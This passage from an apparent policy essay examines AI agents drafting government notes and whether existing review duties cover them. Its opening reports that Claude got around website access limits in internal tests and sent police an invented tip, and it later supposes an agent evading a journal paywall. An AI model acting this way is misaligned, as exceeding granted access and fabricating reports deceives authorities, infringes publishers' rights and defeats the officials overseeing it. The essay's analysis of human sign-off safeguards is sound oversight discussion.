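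Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude sent the police an invented tip in one case. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and considered the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

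The workaround for paid data matters most for the rent-subsidy note, because journals often charge for access to studies. A human drafter who hits a paywall asks the library or cites something else. An agent trying to cite three studies might get around the paywall, and the department could then have copied a publisher's text without permission, possibly without any official knowing, which would be worse. Readers could not detect this from the note, since the citation would be real and the figures might be correct.

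Anthropic has not published how often this happens as a share of all tasks, so departments cannot get a rate from the report. The report is stronger evidence that supervision can fail. The model's developer ran the tests with better access to the logs than any customer would have, and the unwanted actions still reached real websites.

### Do existing duties extend to agents?

One view is that the existing rules need no change to cover these agents. The senior official who sends a note to the minister is responsible for its contents, whoever or whatever wrote them. Officials already sign papers that junior colleagues drafted from studies the signatory has never opened. The law also mostly regulates the result. The National Archives of Australia points out that the Archives Act applies to records regardless of the technology that created them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model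 AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organisations in Singapore remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even though the framework is voluntary. On this view, an official who let agents circulate an unread note would have done the job badly, and an employer can already deal with that.

The argument is convincing about responsibility but much less so about procedure, because many of the drafting rules take effect when a person does something, such as typing a prompt, noticing an odd figure or telling a manager. If an agent takes that step, or nobody does, the rule may never apply. The official is still responsible for a mistake, but didn't get the chance to prevent it that the rules assumed they would have.

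The comparison with a junior colleague is also weaker than it sounds. A junior civil servant who misreads a study has the same duty of honesty as the person who signs the note, can explain where the 13% came from, and will probably be more careful afterwards. An agent has no duties, so the official who hands it the work is solely responsible for a note they know less about than if they had drafted it.

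The opposing view is that the rules assume a person reads every draft, so governments need new ones for agents. The wording often supports this. Australia's industry department, for example, promises that a person reviews and validates AI-generated content. But requiring someone to read everything would be excessive for low-risk text. If agents produce 500 summaries of public meetings, an official who checks 25 of them carefully may find more errors than one who skims them all. That would be human-out-of-the-loop oversight, which the Australian criterion does not currently allow. As Epoch did with its charts, departments could reserve it for tasks on which agents' work has usually met the standard, which do not yet include advice to ministers.

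A small change would fix most of the procedure for the rent-subsidy note. The agents could research, write and check the note overnight, but the software would not let them send it or file it as final until a named official had opened and released it. The guides already include similar checks for other actions. The DTA recommends advance approval for payments and mass notifications, and one of Digital NSW's example workflows puts a person between the agent that retrieves data and the agent that replies to the public. The department would lose very little time, because finance and legal staff would not read the note overnight anyway.

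An official in a hurry could release a note without reading it, as people already do with papers they are supposed to clear. But the log would record who released it and how long they had it open, and the duties to disclose, check and keep records would again apply to a particular person at a particular time.

This safeguard would be weaker if finance and legal also used agents to read and comment on incoming papers. The comments waiting at nine o'clock might then come from software too, and the note could be cleared with no human reader except the drafter. The DTA expects agents to coordinate and negotiate with agents in other organisations, so this is plausible. A department would have to decide whether an agent's comment counts as clearance, and tell the people who rely on that clearance.
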